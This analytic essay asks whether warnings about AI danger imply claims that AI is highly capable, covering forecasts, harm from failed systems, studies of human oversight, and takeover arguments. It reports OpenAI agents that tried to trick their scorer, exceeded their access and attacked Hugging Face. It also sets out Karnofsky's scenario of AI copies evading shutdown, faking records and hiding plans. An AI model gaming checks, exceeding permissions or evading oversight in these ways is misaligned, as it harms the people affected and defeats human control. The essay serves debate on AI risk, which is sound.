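A warner who says "act now" needs another claim besides the conditional. It could be a *trajectory premise*, a claim about how soon AI development will produce the dangerous kind of system, or a claim about how long preparation will take.

Suppose a warner sees a 20 percent chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI system by 2050, and a 10 percent chance that it causes a catastrophe if built. Multiplying these gives a 2 percent chance of catastrophe from a system built by 2050. The warner has said nothing about present systems. Two people could agree on the 20 percent even if one thought today's chatbots were nearly intelligent and the other thought them a dead end, because 24 years is long enough for researchers to try several other methods.

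If the date changes from 2050 to 2030 and both percentages stay the same, the answer is still 2 percent. The 20 percent now needs new support, but the 10 percent doesn't, because it concerns what the system would do whenever it arrived. As of October 2026, the end of 2030 is a little over four years away, so a warner who gives the dangerous system a 20 percent chance of arriving by then must think that present systems are already close to it or are improving very fast.

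A warning that AI will soon be dangerous can assume that today's systems are already close to dangerous or that they are improving quickly. Suppose a dangerous system would have to complete tasks that take a person 1,000 hours, and today's best systems can manage one-hour tasks. The length of task they can manage would have to double about ten times. It would have to double every five months to reach 1,000 hours by the end of 2030, but only about every two and a half years to reach it by the end of 2050. If today's systems could already manage 60-hour tasks, four doublings would be enough, and one every 13 months would meet the 2030 date. So someone who warns of danger by 2030 can still think today's systems are poor, but then has to defend a claim about how fast they are improving, which can also be exaggerated.

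One way to avoid both claims is to hold, like some writers whom Bareis and colleagues mention, that advanced AI depends on a new idea that nobody can foresee. Such an idea might come next year, whatever today's systems are like. But it might equally come in 2060, so this view gives little support to a figure as high as 20 percent by 2030.

A warning can be urgent simply because preparation takes a long time. Russell pointed out in *Human Compatible* that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would say it was too soon to worry, because it would take so long to build the means of deflecting it. If a dangerous AI system might arrive in 2050 and the necessary laws, treaties and research would take 25 years, people should have started already. If they would take two years, people could wait until 2048. So a critic can't conclude from a call to act now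 that the warner thinks AI is nearly superhuman, because the warner may only think that governments are slow.

### The pause letter and the end of the decade

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The most alarming part of the letter is the question of whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The words "might eventually" describe a possibility at some unspecified time, so the question taken alone implies nothing about GPT-4.

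But the signatories wanted an immediate pause, and one reason they gave was that "Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". This is an explicit claim about present capability, so nobody has to infer it from premise 2 (that only a very capable system could cause great harm). Critics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought it overblown. The signatories also gave reasons about speed and preparation, saying that laboratories were in an out-of-control race and that nobody was planning for the results with enough care.

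If GPT-4 had been much worse than the signatories thought, they would have had to withdraw the sentence about human-competitive systems, and their case for pausing that spring would have been weaker. Their question about nonhuman minds would have remained open. It also remained open after the next three and a half years passed without a catastrophe, which Serazio emphasizes.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This reports other people's belief, but Coxon also accused them of "gambling with our lives", so readers may fairly take the post as an endorsement. The end of the decade was then a little over three years away, or a little over four if the decade includes 2030. Since the warning was about superintelligence, Coxon needs the trajectory premise that there is a real chance of somebody building one in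 that time. Coxon also told readers not to "underestimate the power of this technology", which could refer to today's models or to what they may become. On either reading, Coxon makes at least the weaker claim in line 3 of the critics' argument, that AI may soon be very capable, which a warning about the year 2100 would not have included.

A longer deadline weakens that commitment but doesn't remove it. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent. This implies at least a 10 percent chance that, by 2036, somebody will build AI that could cause extinction, though it leaves open how capable that AI would have to be.

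The computer scientist Cal Newport attacked this premise in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, soon after Coxon's post appeared. He wrote that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that if they are, we are "many, many key technical innovations away". He thinks that making language models larger won't be nearly enough, and that the companies avoid the problem by claiming their models will work out the rest for themselves. If Newport is right, P(S) is tiny for any date this decade, and so is the chance of the catastrophe Coxon described.

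None of this counts against the conditional claim that a superintelligence, if anyone ever built one, might kill everyone. Newport describes the systems that the warners fear as "much too capable for us to control", and he doesn't argue that such systems would be safe. He also warns about present AI. He blames OpenAI's pursuit of superintelligence for the attack on the software company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into its systems during a test, and he expects more "cyber mayhem" if the companies carry on as they are. In his account, the agents were a common technology that OpenAI had used recklessly. So he can consistently hold both of his views, that present AI is dangerous and that the companies' forecasts are absurd.

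### Pointing to today's models

Newport gives little evidence for his claim about the missing innovations, and a reader challenged it in the comments. The reader wrote that early in 2026 the best models scored no more than 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, and that by September they had "completely solved it". Many warners support a trajectory premise in this way, by pointing to what models can do now or to how quickly that has changed.

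Someone who cites a present model as a warning about future AI must be able to defend the description of what the model did and the claim that this is evidence about later systems, but need not claim that the present model could cause the catastrophe. Similarly, a seismologist who cites small tremors as evidence of a coming earthquake has to accept that the tremors happened, that they were as strong as reported and that tremors of this sort tend to come before larger ones. She can accept all this without claiming that the tremors themselves could knock down a house.

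Either claim can be inflated. "Completely solved" is a claim about what present models can do, and Newport's reader gave no evidence for it. If the models had solved only most of the test, the reader would have exaggerated, though the improvement would still have been very large.

The reader's other claim, that the improvement makes the missing innovations likely within a few years, is harder to establish. Another reader replied that such tests measure well-contained knowledge, not raw intelligence. Bareis and colleagues report a similar objection from researchers who study benchmarks, that people draw conclusions about general ability from a score in one area. This objection doesn't show that progress will stop, and if the reader reported the rise correctly, such a large one within a year is at least some evidence against Newport's confidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how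 closely solving unfamiliar games resembles the abilities that a superintelligence would need.

A warner who relies on evidence of this kind commits to more than one who makes only a conditional claim. Suppose somebody argues from the ARC scores that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and a critic shows that the scores mean less than they seem to. The warner can't reply that the warning was only ever conditional, because the argument for 2030 depended on the scores. The criticism doesn't refute the conditional claim, but the warner must find other evidence for the date or give it up.

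## Danger that comes from incompetence

Some systems have ruined people's lives by working badly, which is evidence against premise 2, that only a very capable system could cause great harm. The argument that a warning is also a boast rests on that premise. Michigan used an algorithm called MIDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims, and it falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, one of the people it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

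*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with Russell's case. It is an example of *danger from incompetence*, which is harm caused by a system failing at a task people rely on it to do. Anyone who warns about MIDAS is saying that it can't distinguish fraud from honest claims, which doesn't inflate its capability.

Raji and colleagues started from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the harm came from a failure of the technology, and sorted the failures into four groups:

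- **Impossible tasks**, such as working out from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a criminal.
- **Engineering failures**, such as a smoke alarm that people could switch off with a wave of the hand, and could also, as its maker found in testing, switch off by accident.
- **Failures after deployment**, as when police in Las Vegas ran unsuitable photographs through a facial recognition system.
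- **Communication failures**, as when a start-up sold accounting software whose work was mostly done by human accountants.

One of their examples of an engineering failure concerns English exams in Britain. In 2014 the BBC found that some foreign students were paying other people to sit the exams. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exams, used voice recognition to look for stand-ins. It classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. The Home Office had nobody who could check these results, but it began cancelling visas anyway. Experts later put the error rate at between 1 and 30 percent. If those rates apply to the roughly 34,000 tests that ETS called invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 were probably genuine. Even the low figure means hundreds of false accusations by a system to which the Home Office had given so much power over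 people's visas.

### Warners who think little of the systems

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is the clearest counterexample to premise 2. In March 2023 he wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have little to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was worried in the near term about "Mediocre AI" that is unreliable but widely deployed. He pointed to a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, even though their output often includes made-up information.

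Marcus argued that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", which is often a matter of access. In his example, a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. The idiot has very little capability but enormous delegated power, so Marcus can warn of terrible harm from AI without rating its capability any higher.

Some of the dangers on Marcus's list do require capable models. He cites a Europol report on criminals using language models to write more convincing phishing messages, which requires a model that is good at imitating people's writing. But this is a modest claim about something the models could already do. Marcus also signed the pause letter, with its claim that current systems were becoming "human-competitive". People who sign a letter are answerable for its claims, so signing committed him to more than his essay did.

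Marcus still has a low opinion of the technology. In June 2023, he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now" but worried about systems that people don't control well (Taipei Times, 2023). In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he again says that language models fall short of what their developers promised, and that nobody can really align them, or get them to do what people want.

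Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the letter's picture of AI entirely. Their reply on AI Snake Oil, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, called the letter criti-hype. They agreed that misinformation, harm to workers and safety were among the main risks of AI, but thought the letter described the wrong version of each.

The letter asked whether machines should flood us with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that distributing propaganda is harder than writing it, and worried more about people relying on text that sounds right but is wrong. The news site CNET, for example, used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. The letter also warned of losing control of civilization. Narayanan and Kapoor worried instead that hackers would hijack AI assistants to leak personal data or shut down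 other systems. They stressed that models were already vulnerable, so this danger did not require a leap in capability.

Their answer to the letter's question about automating every job, by contrast, doesn't depend on AI failing. They expected companies to use AI to take power from workers, as when developers built image generators from artists' work without paying the artists. For this to matter, an image generator has to be good enough to compete with an artist, but it needn't be nearly able to replace everybody.

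Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about the models of spring 2023. Later models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but over-reliance on them might not be less dangerous, because people may check a better system less carefully.

### How a better system can do more harm

A simple model of the harm that a system's mistakes cause is

expected harm = decisions × error rate × share of errors not caught × loss per error

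Suppose two systems each make a million decisions. System A makes ten times as many mistakes as System B, so people watch it closely and catch nearly all of them. System B is so reliable that people have half stopped looking. (The numbers are invented.)

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Errors | 100,000 (10%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Errors people catch | 99,000 (99%) | 5,000 (50%) |
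| Errors that do harm | 1,000 (0.1% of decisions) | 5,000 (0.5% of decisions) |

If each uncaught error costs £200, System A does £200,000 of harm and System B, the better system, does £1 million, five times as much. If System B's good record also leads its owners to give it ten times as many decisions, it does fifty times as much harm as System A.

More capable systems are often safer. If people caught 99 percent of System B's errors too, it would do only a tenth of the harm that System A does. If they caught only 90 percent, the two systems would be equally harmful. So knowing only how much harm a system does isn't enough to work out how capable it is, or vice versa. The critics, however, infer great capability from great harm.

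The answer is more comforting if people stay equally careful as AI improves. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats a person and an AI as two checks on the same hazard, so that an accident happens only if both miss it. If the person misses 20 percent of hazards and the AI misses 40 percent, together they miss 8 percent (0.2 × 0.4). If the AI misses only 30 percent, together they miss 6 percent. But if the better AI made the person relax and miss 30 percent as well, together they would miss 9 percent, more than before the AI improved.

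### Whether people relax when the AI improves

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, judging only by how good at maths the candidate seemed. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test in an international survey, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, one that was right about 75 percent of the time, or none. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practised on the first 12 applications, and he analysed the other 32.

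Recruiters followed the AI that was 85 percent accurate on 74 percent of applications, and the one that was 75 percent accurate on only 53 percent. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the more accurate AI spent roughly the same time, and those with the less accurate one spent about 10 seconds longer.

The effect on accuracy is much less clear. Recruiters made the right choice 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 74.4 percent with the better AI and 75.4 percent with the weaker one. A gap like that between the two AIs would occur by chance about half the time. On a ten-point score that also counted how confident the recruiters were, recruiters with the weaker AI had a larger lead, but that result was borderline (p was 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

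These averages also allow a rough estimate of how many of the AI's mistakes the recruiters caught, because anyone who overrules a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question ends up with the right one. In 100 applications, the weaker AI made about 25 mistakes. The recruiters overruled it 47 times, and to reach 75 right answers they must have corrected about 24 of its mistakes and rejected about 23 pieces of good advice. The better AI made about 15 mistakes, of which they corrected only about 8, and they rejected about 18 pieces of good advice. So about seven of the better AI's mistakes got through, against one or two of the weaker AI's. (Catching 24 mistakes out of 25 looks too good for people who got 28 in 100 wrong on their own, so the estimate can't bear much weight.)

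This resembles the invented example, except that the two groups made about the same number of wrong decisions in total. The simple model leaves out the harm people do when they overrule a system that is right. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85 percent by following it every time, so closer attention made them less accurate. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The two AIs differed in their descriptions (one had performed "very well" and the other "well") as well as their scores, and nobody can tell which difference mattered. Collins is more hopeful about the findings on time and effort. The experiment is decent evidence that better AI makes people less attentive, but poor evidence that it makes them worse at the job.

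More recent work gives a reason to expect the same effect. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable an AI is, the harder and more expensive it becomes to motivate people to oversee it. Suppose a manager audits 100 of an AI's decisions to see whether the person checking them was careful. If the AI errs once in ten decisions, the manager will find plenty of mistakes that a lazy checker missed. If it errs once in a thousand, there is only about a 10 percent chance that the 100 decisions contain any mistake, so the manager usually can't tell a lazy checker from a careful one.

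Doctors also miss an AI's mistakes once they have come to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

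In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, the AI became less reliable as the experiment went on. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned this afterwards, and when the researchers asked them directly, only 18 said they had noticed. Both medical experiments show that people can miss a large share of an AI's errors, but neither compared a better AI with a worse one, so they don't show that people miss more as the AI improves.

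AI agents may be even harder to check. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) calls failure a normal part of such systems and notes that an agent can seem to have succeeded when it has cut corners or lost track of important information. While a recruiter can reread the application, someone checking an agent may have to reconstruct dozens of steps to find the one that went wrong.

### Misdirected competence

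*Misdirected competence* is harm that occurs because a system does well at something nobody wanted done. A guard dog causes this kind of harm if it learns to lift the latch on its gate and goes off to chase the neighbour's sheep. Misuse is different because somebody does want the harm, as when a fraudster asks a language model for a phishing email.

Someone who warns that a capable AI system will pursue the wrong goals does have to claim that the system has some ability. Raji and colleagues make this point against people who fear that AI will work too well: "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all." They add that people who worry about giving AI the wrong goals assume the industry can get AI systems to carry out any goal it states clearly. That goes too far, because a system may be able to cause harm even if its developers can't get it to follow a simple instruction.

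The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved both ability and failure. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software weaknesses. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes models that hacked their way out of a test, which makes them sound formidable.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports part of that description. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Working together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

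But METR also describes a series of failures. The agents were not isolated from one another as intended. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and these agents began looking for ways to trick the automatic scorer. They spent much of their effort trying to get past a check on how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put that check in place. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort to find out how the scorer worked.

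Anyone who cites the incident as a warning is committed to claiming that the agents could coordinate and break into a company's systems. METR's report is good evidence for that, although its investigators had so many records to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". The person giving the warning need not claim that the agents understood their situation well, because by METR's account they had misunderstood it. The same agents would have done much less harm if OpenAI had isolated them properly.

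An AI system can also be excellent at one thing and poor at most others. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. That prediction includes a large capability claim, which needs evidence about the one dangerous area. It doesn't imply that the same system would be good at ordinary tasks such as answering emails.

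### When people rely on a system that doesn't work

A defender of the critics' argument might say that danger from incompetence supports it. On this view, people rely on a bad system because somebody told them it was good, so the hype came first. A warning that the system doesn't work is the opposite of an advertisement.

There is good support for the idea that overstating what AI can do creates danger. Raji and colleagues count overstated claims among the causes of failure. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reproduces their classification, says that confusion about what AI can do leads to unrealistic expectations and over-reliance. It adds that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk.

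The second part is also right, but it counts against premise 2. If a warning of serious harm can be the opposite of an advertisement, warning of serious harm doesn't by itself advertise anything. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna warn of wrongful arrests and routine discrimination while rejecting talk of human extinction as hype. Critics of hype could not write such warnings if premise 2 were true of every serious harm. The critic can still say, and nobody would dispute, that people who warn about a system's great abilities are claiming it has them.

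Harm from failure doesn't always depend on hype, either. New York's transport authority tried out a facial recognition system with a reported error rate of 100 percent, and according to Raji and colleagues the programme went ahead anyway. They also suggest that public agencies sometimes use algorithms as a smokescreen for unpopular policies, and such an agency may not care whether the algorithm works. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent less time on applications when they had the better AI, even though he had told them honestly how often it was wrong.

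### How large a failure can get

The critic could reply that premise 2 was always about catastrophes, and that failures like MIDAS stay small by comparison. Such failures might well stay small, because operators tend to switch off a system once it fails badly enough for everyone to see, and people take more care when more is at stake.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested the second of these in five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. When accuracy wasn't paid for, participants who could see the advice answered more questions than those who couldn't, felt more confident, and were right about a third as often. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants asked for advice less and got more answers right, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. The payments were small, so the experiments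 suggest only that raising the stakes a little doesn't solve the problem. A surgeon or a general might be much more careful.

Neither reason limits the harm, because two of the four terms in the model have little to do with how good the system is. One is the number of decisions. A careless fraud investigator might wrongly accuse a few hundred people in a career, whereas MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases because Michigan used it on so many claims. The other is the loss per error, which depends on what people connect the system to. A program that misreads one number in a thousand is a nuisance in a spreadsheet but could kill somebody if it controls an infusion pump.

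Marcus's idiot with the nuclear codes is the extreme case of a high loss per error. It shows that great harm doesn't require great intelligence, which refutes premise 2 as a claim about what is possible. It doesn't show that anybody would hand over the codes, and governments have strong reasons not to. So the critic could adopt a weaker premise, that great harm *usually* requires a very capable system, because people seldom trust a poor one with anything important. That may be true, although the Home Office trusted a voice test that it couldn't check. But the critic can't infer what a particular warner thinks of AI from what is usually true, and has to look at what that warner says will go wrong.

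## Whether an AI takeover requires superhuman ability

In an AI *takeover*, AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. Premise 2, that only a very capable system could cause great harm, looks stronger for a warning of takeover than for any other warning, because people would presumably fight back. A voice test, by contrast, can wrongly accuse thousands of students without having to outwit anyone.

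Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system that doesn't seek power may do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people intervene. A system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it, and succeeding would take some kind of ability.

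How much ability it takes is in dispute, partly because "superhuman" can mean several things. A warner might have in mind:

- AI that is better than the best humans at nearly everything
- AI that is better than the best humans at a few tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy
- AI that is no better than a skilled human, but far more numerous or much faster.

A pocket calculator is better than any human at long division, but it meets none of these descriptions, because being good at long division no longer gives anyone power over others.

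### Better than us at nearly everything

The classic argument that AI could take over assumes a superintelligence, which Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, summarises what Bostrom thought such a system could do. It could do its own AI research to build a still better system, break into software all over the world, manipulate people and make a great deal of money. It could also plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people might notice and stop. Eventually it could develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build and can overpower the world's armies.

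Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from a similar starting point in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Book Review*, a sympathetic account of the book, explains that the title is short for the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer agrees, but would say "probably dies". Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superintelligence has no standard definition. He defines it as a system better than any human at every cognitive task, and likely better than all humans combined.

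Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one mind can be smarter than another, despite the objection that intelligence consists of many skills (*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on their book's website). If you compose better music than your sister and she writes better novels, it may be impossible to say which of you is smarter. But if she is better than you at two thousand things and you are better at one, it would be silly to insist that you are equals.

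Assuming superhuman ability makes it easier to conclude that an AI could take over. If an AI system were better at planning, persuasion and weapons research than all of humanity combined, it would be surprising if people won a fight against it. But a sceptic can then reject the whole argument by denying that anyone will ever build such a system, so warners have good reason to ask whether a less capable system could also take over.

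### Better at the tasks that confer power

Carlsmith's argument requires superhuman ability only at certain tasks. He calls a system's capabilities "advanced" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that "when performed at advanced levels grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The "system" may be many smaller systems working together, as long as they almost fully automate the tasks.

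Carlsmith says that advanced capability, as he defines it, doesn't require superintelligence or even artificial general intelligence. A system could qualify by being the world's best hacker and strategist, even if it couldn't write a decent poem. He considers such a system dangerous in the relevant way only if it also meets two other conditions. It must use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that model must be good enough to represent what the system would gain from having power over people. He calls the second condition strategic awareness. A Go program plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

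He admits that his definition includes some systems that might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. He meant it as a rough minimum for danger, not as a level at which takeover becomes likely, and he doubts that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks his argument, sets an even lower threshold, requiring only that AI perform many important tasks "at or above human level".

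A weaker capability claim comes with a less confident conclusion. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and the following year he raised it to more than 10 percent. He also thought it about 65 percent likely that by 2070 people would be able to build, and afford, the systems he described. Dividing 5 by 65 gives a roughly 8 percent chance of catastrophe if people can build and afford them. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. They also think AI is much harder to control than Carlsmith does, so the difference in confidence isn't only due to their claims about ability.

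### No better than us, but more numerous

Karnofsky thinks the danger remains even if AI is never much more capable than people, so he summarises Bostrom's case but does not rely on it. He leaves the question of motive for later and asks what would happen if AI systems did coordinate to overthrow humanity.

He assumes that around 2036 somebody builds one AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it does, much as developing Windows cost Microsoft far more than it costs you to run it. His figures, which he adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, are 10^30 calculations to train the system and 10^14 calculations per second to run it. So the computing that went into training could instead run the finished system for

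10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years.

That is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky notes that this would equal 6 percent of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion and be more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies side by side. If it took four months, the computers must have been three times as powerful, and could run over 900 million. They might instead run 3 million copies at a hundred times human speed, if the software could use the hardware in that way. The estimate is also sensitive to the cost of running a copy. Karnofsky's figure is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using hers for running costs alone would leave about 30 million copies. (Her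 central estimate for training is much higher than his, so adopting both would increase the number.)

Karnofsky expects the copies to have the skills of well-paid scientists, programmers and traders, so they could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies. They could also research ways of running more copies on the same hardware. He thinks there could quite quickly be billions of them, with an economy at least as large as the human one.

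Karnofsky argues that AI systems could keep people from switching them off by avoiding open conflict until they had somewhere safe to operate. They might pay or threaten people to rent property and servers for them, or find security holes in a company's servers and fake the records to make themselves appear to be working normally. Even if people had kept the number of copies small, one copy that escaped onto rented servers could start the process again. He suggests that anyone who doubts software could do much without a body imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

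Switching off the computers is a more serious problem for the argument than Karnofsky allows, because his copies can be unplugged, unlike the people on his other planet. He admits that his account of how they would avoid this is speculative. It also requires hundreds of millions of copies to keep their plan secret, when just one failing to hide it would expose it. But it isn't absurd to think that numbers can make up for a lack of individual ability, as they did for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

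### Cortés and Pizarro

Karnofsky's AI systems win because they have the resources of a large country. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues from history that even a system that started in one laboratory, with hardly any money, might not need an overwhelming advantage of some other kind.

His examples are Hernán Cortés, who invaded the Aztec Empire in 1519, Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Incas in the 1530s, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Their weapons were better than their opponents', but not so much better that resistance was impossible. The Spaniards fought mostly with swords because their guns took two minutes to reload. Many gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. The Spaniards were almost wiped out several times.

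Kokotajlo concludes that conquest is largely a diplomatic process. A conqueror can beat one rival, recruit the losers and use them against the next, so he doesn't have to be stronger than everybody at once. According to Kokotajlo, 98 percent of Cortés's army were native allies. Kokotajlo would have expected the conquistadors to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, but they defeated empires about 10,000 times bigger.

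These cases refute the idea that a small force can conquer only if it is stronger than all its opponents combined, but they are weaker evidence about how often such a force succeeds. When an audience member asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve expeditions found little and died of starvation or something similar. Smallpox also killed a great many Aztecs and Incas, though it can't explain Afonso's victories around the Indian Ocean. And Cortés did not depend on the Aztecs to keep him alive from minute to minute, the way an AI system depends on whoever owns its computers.

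If the comparison with Cortés holds, an AI system needs only about as much advantage over us to take over as he had over his opponents. That still takes considerable ability, since Cortés made long-term plans in an unfamiliar country and persuaded thousands of people to fight for him.

### How much power intelligence brings

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, attacks the link between intelligence and power in *2023 Or, Why I am Not a Doomer* (2026). He complains that people who worry about AI safety too readily assume that a superintelligence could do anything. He cites Yudkowsky's claim that one could work out the theory of relativity from a few frames of film of a falling apple. He also cites Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI designs a strand of genetic material that leads to a molecular technology powerful enough to take over the world. Ball says that if he thought AI could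 develop such technology overnight, he too would support a ban on AI development.

Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, and argues that many important facts can't be found that way. Suppose a superintelligence has a map of a dry planet that is about to get rain. Ball thinks no amount of intelligence could work out exactly where the rivers will run in 50 years faster than the rivers themselves form. Other facts can only be learned through experiments, which take time and money. Still others are spread among the employees of a firm such as the chip-maker TSMC, and no single employee knows them all. Taking over the world would require capital, hidden knowledge and dealings with many unpredictable systems, all while getting past human oversight. Ball thinks this combination would defeat even a hostile superintelligence with no safeguards on it.

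*The Power of Intelligence* supports part of this with physics. In a chaotic system, uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until it affects things we can see, and no intelligence can remove it. But a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that a good plan needn't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A general who can't forecast next month's weather can still prepare for both sun and rain.

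*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, one of several replies to Ball, calls him one of the more thoughtful voices in AI policy but says that he gets this question "seriously wrong". The simplest reply is that an AI system only has to be better than we are to defeat us, not all-powerful. Human conquerors couldn't predict the course of rivers either, and they had to raise money and learn other people's secrets. The system also wouldn't have to start with nothing if people had already put AI in charge of laboratories, factories and weapons.

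This reply defeats the argument from omnipotence, but not Ball's point about the number of steps. Suppose a takeover takes ten steps, and the AI system has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each. If one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If it can retry each failed step once, its chance of success rises to 96 percent per step and about 66 percent overall. This calculation treats the attempts as independent. The chance of a takeover therefore depends heavily on whether people would notice a failed attempt and respond to it. Ball assumes that human oversight would often catch the system, while Karnofsky expects it to wait until it is ready and hide what it is doing.

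Four years earlier, Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) had collected reasons to doubt that intelligence brings power. It compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people have discovered, made and organised. Grace finds that even within one society, intelligence makes less difference than one might expect. Very roughly, people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but doesn't give them control over others.

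Grace's best example is the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, worked on it. She says that anyone who expects a machine somewhat smarter than one person to invent better weapons by itself is wrong by a factor of about 100,000. She also notes that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a competent human at noughts and crosses, and the same may be true of some important tasks.

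This is a strong objection to stories in which one slightly superhuman machine quickly takes over the world. It is much weaker against Karnofsky's scenario, in which 300 million AI copies would outnumber the staff of the Manhattan Project by 3,000 to one. Grace accepts that quantity matters. She thinks AI systems with a combined ability slightly greater than von Neumann's probably couldn't take over, and that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Karnofsky's 300 million copies fall between these two cases.

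Grace adds that power depends on what society lets you do as well as on ability. AI systems may have no right to own property, and their wages may go to their owners, so they could be very capable and still have little delegated power. She also observes that large corporations pursue goals and can do far more than any individual, yet they haven't taken control from humanity. A warner can answer that corporations consist of people, who may refuse to help. But as Grace says, the argument must then depend on that difference, not just on the claim that something more capable than a person would take over.

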